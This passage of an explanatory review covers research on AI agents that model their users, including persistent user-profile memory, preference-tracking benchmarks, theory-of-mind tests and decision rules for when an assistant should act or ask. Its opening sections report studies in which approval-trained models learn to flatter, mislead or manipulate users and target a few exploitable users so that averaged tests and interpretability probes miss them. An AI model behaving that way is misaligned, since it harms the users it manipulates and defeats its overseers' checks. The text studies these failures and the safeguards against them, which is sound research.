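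Her assistant could make this harder to work out by occasionally declining other afternoons too, though she would lose some convenient meeting times. Here, the planning researchers' technique for hiding a goal protects the user. A complete ban on hiding information would therefore be a mistake, although the other people might fairly object if the assistant lied to them. To choose well, the assistant needs to model what other people and their assistants can infer.

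### Which safeguards could work?

The most direct safeguard is to reward something other than approval. This worked well for Wen and colleagues, but few everyday tasks have known correct answers. Nobody can look up whether the laboratory head accepted the right meeting, and she may not know herself for months.

When training has to rely on people's judgements, paid annotators may be safer than users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many annotators share. Wen and colleagues show that these shared weaknesses are still enough to cause problems.

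Developers also use AI judges, which can reward flattery by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One guide rewarded responses that avoided "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause this problem and trained a small model with each guide. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the guides favoured the opposite values. Developers could reduce this modest difference by reading and rewriting their guides.

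Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and started discouraging users from booking at all, a form of manipulation that was harder to spot. In one response, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data worked even less well. The model still encouraged harmful habits when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it did better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so developers who relied on those tests would have thought it was safer.

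Tests that average results over all users can easily miss a model that targets a few of them. If 2% of users receive harmful advice, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of those users. A standard test may never trigger the harmful advice if it contains none of the cues the model has learned to recognise. Developers therefore need to test with the kinds of people a model might exploit.

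Looking inside the model is not yet a reliable alternative. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly in another model. On their own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, the probe did little better than chance. This is a problem for Garrabrant's hope of telling from the inside what a system is thinking about, although he proposed looking for any thoughts about people, which might be easier to detect than deception.

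Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or summarising a user's profile when a task calls for correction or disagreement. The calendar assistant needs the laboratory head's priorities to arrange her week, but it can tell her whether her grant proposal has a flaw without information about how she feels about criticism. Withholding that information could, however, make it harder for the assistant to explain the flaw in a way she will understand. The assistant would also have to recognise which kind of task it has, and her earlier conversations could still influence it.

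Mirsky and colleagues propose judging an assistant by whether people delegate to it, check its work and step in at the right times, rather than by whether they approve of it. This makes flattery less rewarding, because an assistant that wins too much trust would score badly. But someone still has to decide how much trust the assistant deserves, which requires independent evidence of how well it performs.

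The benefit of combining several safeguards depends on whether they fail for the same reason. Suppose three safeguards each have a 60% chance of preventing an accident. The chance that at least one works is 94% if they fail independently, but only 60% if they always fail together. This is a good reason to include some safeguards that do not depend on human judgement, even in a system that models people. A fixed limit on how many meetings the calendar assistant can cancel in a day would still apply if the assistant had learned to flatter the laboratory head. Requiring her approval for every cancellation might not help, because the assistant might be able to get it by flattering her.

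## What research does the argument call for, and how far has it come?

The argument that agents need models of human behaviour calls for researchers to build those models and test whether they help. In 2019, Kambhampati listed the problems they would have to solve. In November 2026, Mirsky and colleagues published a newer list. They are members of the multi-agent systems community, which studies how software agents deal with each other and with people. They organised the list around five challenges and a running example, a personal assistant that plans its user's week with access to her calendar and email.

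| Challenge in 2026 | Closest challenge in 2019 | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Modelling mental states and recognising intentions | Language models can suggest what unfamiliar behaviour means |
| Authority and commitments | Helping without being asked | Agents carry out long tasks, and their users may want to keep some decisions for themselves |
| Disagreement and explanation | Behaving as people expect and explaining decisions | People should be able to challenge the reasons, as well as hear them |
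| Strategic influence | Earning trust | Trust should match how well the agent performs |
| Learning in both directions | Learning a human model from past interactions | Researchers should also measure what the person learns |

What an agent may do without asking matters more now because agents can do much more. Kambhampati's robots worked in small test environments, where designers had listed what each action required and what it changed. An assistant in 2026 can start from a one-line request and use tools that send messages or spend money. Its user may be happy to let it gather information but expect to make the final decision herself. If it asks her to approve every step, it saves her little work, and she may stop reading the requests.

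The goal for trust has changed too. Kambhampati wanted agents to win people's trust, though he already saw that an assistant with a good model of its user could tell her white lies to get her to eat healthily. Mirsky and colleagues are also concerned about people trusting agents too much. *Towards AI-Sympathy Using Agents* (Rodriguez, Logan and Thangarajah, 2026) adds that researchers have paid much less attention to how far agents should trust people. For example, a rescue drone might need to recognise that an exhausted operator is more likely to give it a wrong instruction.

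Obtaining a human model is still difficult. Kambhampati's group mostly studied how an agent should use a model it already had. This was reasonable in the search-and-rescue example because the robot and its commander started with the same map. A personal assistant has no such starting point. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, lists twelve things that users and modern agents struggle to tell each other, including which preferences the agent should respect, what it should do differently next time and which past interactions still matter. An agent that forgets its user after every session cannot handle the last two.

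### A user model that keeps its evidence

A language model can give a plausible account of what someone wants but then fail to stick to it, or fail to revise it when the evidence changes. Mirsky and colleagues therefore suggest having the language model propose interpretations of what the person says and does, and storing each interpretation in a separate, explicit record with its evidence, uncertainty and history. Older agent programs already kept explicit lists of beliefs, goals and intentions, but engineers had to write much of the content by hand, whereas a language model can produce a first draft of it.

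In the calendar example, one entry might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | She puts budget reviews before student meetings |
| Where it applies | At work, during term |
| Evidence | She accepted three reviews when students had also asked to meet her |
| Confidence | 95% |
| History | 50% before the first review |
| Last checked | Never confirmed with her |

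Suppose the assistant discovers that the students' invitations went to her spam folder. It can look up and withdraw the conclusions that relied on those three choices. It could not do this if it had only the summary "prefers budget reviews". Even with the record, the language model can still misread evidence, so someone has to check its interpretations.

SAMI, an agent that introduces online students at Georgia Tech to classmates with similar interests, shows why correction matters. It has served more than 11,000 users, and they often asked for changes to what it had recorded about them. Suppose a student writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as her current location. A paper in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a workshop volume on theory of mind in AI, describes a second layer for SAMI. When the student complains, this layer finds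 the step that caused the mistake, replaces Seoul with Atlanta and tells her what went wrong.

The program in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, which the first section introduced, comes close to the full design. Besides a confidence score, it stores the observations behind each statement about the user, the reasoning and a rate at which the statement goes out of date. When the program searches its record, it multiplies each statement's relevance by:

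exp(−2 × rate × age in days)

A statement keeps 82% of its relevance after a day if its decay rate is 0.1, but only 14% if the rate is 1. A fact such as "she is a doctoral student" should therefore have a low rate, and "she is fixing a memory leak" a high one.

New observations can change both the statement and its confidence score. In the researchers' example, the program first records, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that someone sometimes looks at ice cream recipes while writing. After he sends recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the program changes the statement to say that recipes regularly distract him, and raises the confidence to 10. The language model generates these numbers without calculating them by Bayes' rule, and two observations seem too few to justify certainty.

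Eighteen people tested the program on their last 200 emails and judged 76% of its statements correct, including every statement with the highest confidence. The researchers graded the confidence scores by the average squared gap between each score and the truth (1 for a correct statement, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The full program scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that could not search its older statements. Assigning 76% confidence to every statement would have scored about 0.18. The full program did little better than this, mostly because it assigned too little confidence to true statements.

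One participant's program drew a confident conclusion about her interests from a phishing email. With the evidence attached, a user can at least trace such a mistake to its source. Participants also flagged 7 of the full program's 180 statements as privacy violations.

### Do lasting user models make agents more useful?

Many agents still remember little about their users. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found five that treated every task as new. Five others, which programmers use interactively, kept some information between sessions. One kept a settings file that the user wrote, and another let the language model write instructions for itself.

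In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent a partner agent whose only job was to model the developer using it. The partner keeps three layers of memory: complete records of past sessions, an analysis of each session, and an overall profile of the developer's habits and preferences. When an instruction is unclear, the coding agent can ask its partner what the developer probably means. The partner reads the profile, looks up older sessions if necessary and makes a suggestion, such as adding tests for a new function.

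To test this, the researchers turned 453 real coding sessions into 15 developer profiles, each with a history of 20 sessions. They then rewrote 500 software problems as vague requests from simulated developers with these profiles. Using Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, the agent with the partner solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary agent. Letting the ordinary agent search the old sessions itself was less useful. It then had to interpret the raw history as well as fix the program. With the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching reduced the share of problems solved from 18.7% to 14.4%.

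The gap of more than 40 percentage points probably overstates the benefit with real people. Some simulated developers would refuse to answer an agent that asked too many questions at once, so an agent that misjudged them could miss facts it needed. Real developers want the software fixed, so they have a reason to answer. In an easier test without individual profiles or histories, the partner raised the success rate from 51.9% to 63.4%.

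Seventeen professional developers also used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12% after editing them. This suggests that the system often inferred correctly what they wanted. But the study had no control group, so it cannot show whether they finished more work or wrote better software with the system than without it.

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) studied how memory affects an agent that helps people solve problems. After each session, the agent writes notes on how the user likes to work, such as whether she wants several options before she decides. It reads these notes at the start of the next session. The researchers simulated 100 users, each with three preferences, who worked through 20 sessions on each of five kinds of problem.

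With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, memory raised the share of correct final answers from 41.8% to 46.4%. Users also had to restate a preference less often, 1.96 times per session instead of 2.98. A general memory system that mostly stored facts from the conversation raised the share of correct answers to only 43.3%. A smaller model did slightly worse with memory until the researchers trained it to write better notes.

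The test favoured memory, because the simulated users learned nothing from a correct answer if its style broke one of their preferences. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real users might still learn from such an answer. The researchers also had 19 people take on preferences for the study and work with agents over three sessions. By the third session, the median coding conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. Participants found the memory less helpful when they switched between coding, writing and mathematics.

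### When preferences depend on the situation

Someone may want short answers at work and longer ones at home, or stop letting an assistant send messages after it sends one too early. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants can keep track of such preferences. They based four simulated users on characters from two television comedies, changing the names and places so that a language model could not recall the characters. Each user has 14 preferences about how the assistant should behave, with separate settings for work and personal life. Over four simulated months and 99 sessions, the users reveal their preferences by reacting to what the assistant does, and five settings change.

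The assistant then faces new situations where it must choose a setting. The table gives averages for four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the last two columns, a case counts only if the assistant gets both halves right.

| Memory | Correct setting | Correct at work and at home, where they differ | Correct before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
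| Search over old messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Written file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Searching old messages did little better than random guessing, which would find the correct setting 45.2% of the time. Two commercial-style memory systems, which extract facts before storing them, did no better. In one case, every system had stored a user's objection to a reminder that the assistant sent without being asked. When the assistant later had to decide whether to send another, the message search found the earlier reminder but not the objection. The systems failed because they looked for text on the same subject, and a complaint about being interrupted may not mention that subject.

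The written file worked better because the assistant read all of it every time. But the file often didn't record where a preference applied. One user asked the assistant, in a personal session, to handle one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and three of the four models then also followed it in his work sessions, where he wanted something else. An explicit record with a field for the situation might prevent this mistake, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

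### Can a model that passes a theory-of-mind test act on what it knows?

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story about two girls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say that Sally will look in the basket. Researchers can give a language model the same story as text, or a harder one about what one person thinks another believes.

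Mirsky and colleagues report that language models have done well on such tasks, but that their success depends on the wording. In the Sally–Anne story, for example, if the box were made of glass, Sally could see the marble when she came back and would look there. A model that had learned only the usual answer would still answer "the basket". At the workshop behind the *ToM4AI 2026* volume, organisers challenged participants to invent problems that go beyond this story. In a keynote there, the psychologist Geoff Bird called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests. He argued that the core of theory of mind is recognising how a person's traits carry over from one situation to another.

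An assistant that can answer questions about a user's beliefs must also act on those answers. To test the two abilities separately, Li and colleagues told the assistant exactly which setting the user wanted. All four models chose the correct setting at least 96% of the time. But for five of the settings, including short answers and hidden reasoning, the assistant's behaviour matched its correct choice in only 60% of cases. In one case, the assistant chose to hide its reasoning but then returned to its usual way of writing and added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

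The Sally–Anne test would miss this kind of failure because it ends once the test-taker says where Sally will look. An equivalent test for an assistant would continue until Sally had found her marble. If the assistant knows that she is about to look in the wrong place, it should tell her, unless she and Anne are playing a game.

An agent with a better model of people can also please them without improving the result, as the robot's legible motion seemed to do in the tea-making study. Zhou and colleagues found something similar with their simulated developers. The rate of failed tasks with high satisfaction was 21.5% for the agent with a user-modelling partner and 8.8% for the ordinary one. The researchers read 44 of these cases and found that the developers had not been misled about the outcome but were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication. That may be a fair judgement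 of how the agent worked, but satisfaction cannot replace a check on whether the software runs.

### When should an agent act, ask or wait?

An assistant that knows what its user wants can still choose a bad moment to help. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* also describes an assistant that makes suggestions without being asked, and decides whether each one is worth an interruption. It estimates the probability p that the suggestion is useful, the benefit if it is, the cost of a needless interruption and the cost of keeping quiet about something useful. Rearranging the researchers' formula gives a simple threshold. The assistant should interrupt if:

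p > cost of needless interruption ÷ (benefit + cost of keeping quiet + cost of needless interruption)

Suppose a useful reminder has a value of 6 to the laboratory head, a missed one has a value of −3, and a needless interruption also has a value of −3. Her assistant should speak up if the probability that the reminder is useful is above 25%. If she is writing her grant proposal and a needless interruption has a value of −9, the threshold rises to 50%.

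This rule applies to each suggestion separately, so ten suggestions can pass in the same minute. The researchers found that too many passed and limited their assistant to one suggestion a minute. They also had it do some of the work before it interrupted the user. After seeing a wedding invitation, it could look for somewhere to rent a suit, but it would not place an order, because the user could not easily undo that.

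How hard an action is to undo also affects whether the agent should ask first. Suppose the assistant might move a meeting for the laboratory head. Moving it has a value of 5 if she wants the change, and asking her subtracts 1. The table compares the average value of each option when a mistake is hard to undo (a loss of 20) and when it is easier to undo (a loss of 5).

| Probability that she wants the change | Move it, hard to undo | Move it, easier to undo | Ask first | Leave it |
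|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 4.25 | 4.70 | 3.85 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 0 |
| 10% | −17.50 | −4.00 | −0.50 | 0 |

At 90%, the assistant should ask if the change is hard to undo and act if it is easier to undo. If the change is hard to undo and she is busy writing, interrupting her with a question would subtract 4, so asking immediately is worth 0.5. If the assistant waits until she has finished, asking is worth 3.5 again, minus any loss from the delay. It should wait if that loss is less than 1, and otherwise move the meeting without asking. Mirsky and colleagues point out that older research on sharing control between people and machines already dealt with slow replies and actions that are under way when the reply arrives. They suggest applying those methods to language-model agents.

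In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent has to work out what a situation means to the person in it. The same living room calls for different behaviour depending on whether it belongs to that person or to a friend. They propose that an agent should offer help at the right moment, fit it to what the person is doing, how they see the situation and how ready they are to act, and always let them refuse. These principles are sensible, but Jung and colleagues have not yet tested them.

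Language models seem to be bad at judging when to ask questions. In Li and colleagues' test, preferences about what the assistant did, such as whether it checked before acting, were harder to get right than preferences about how it wrote. Without memory, the models did worse than random guessing on the action preferences. Even when the researchers told the models that a user wanted them to gather information by asking questions, the models mostly asked too few and acted on assumptions.

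### What should a long-term test measure?

Most of these results come from simulated users, whose weaknesses an earlier section described. Kambhampati warned engineers in 2019 not to decide by themselves what kind of help people would prefer. Mirsky and colleagues now similarly argue that simulations can reveal failures but cannot show how real people learn, whom they trust or whether they keep control. They want studies that follow people and agents over time and measure whether the agent anticipates people's needs, recovers from misunderstandings and leaves people with knowledge they can use elsewhere.

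**Anticipation** is the easiest of these to measure. Before the laboratory head decides, the calendar assistant could record what it expects her to choose and how confident it is. Researchers could compare its predictions with those of a simple rule, such as "she will do what she did last time", since a rule of this kind predicted investors' trades as well as the best language model did. They could also test the user model directly. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a written description of a user by how closely a simulator given that description reproduces the user's side of a conversation.

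Predictions alone would not show whether the user model helps. To find out, researchers could have the assistant use its memory in some randomly chosen weeks and work without it in others, then compare how many of its decisions the user reversed, how often she had to repeat herself and how much time she spent checking its work.

Researchers could test **recovery from misunderstanding** by causing a misunderstanding. With the laboratory head's consent, they could hide a few students' invitations, as her spam folder did, and let the assistant draw the wrong conclusion. They would then reveal the invitations and count how many more decisions it got wrong. They should also check that it had not overcorrected. For example, if she says that one student can wait until next week, the assistant should not start putting off all of them.

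**What the person has learned** is easy to overlook, because an assistant can do a task well for months while its user understands it less and less. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier tools because it can teach people how to use it. Their rescue drone, for instance, would teach its team to interpret its signals of uncertainty. Researchers could test this teaching with the prediction tasks described earlier, and by asking the laboratory head which of her assistant's decisions she should check. She could also plan a week by herself before she starts using the assistant and again six months later, to show whether she had lost the skill.
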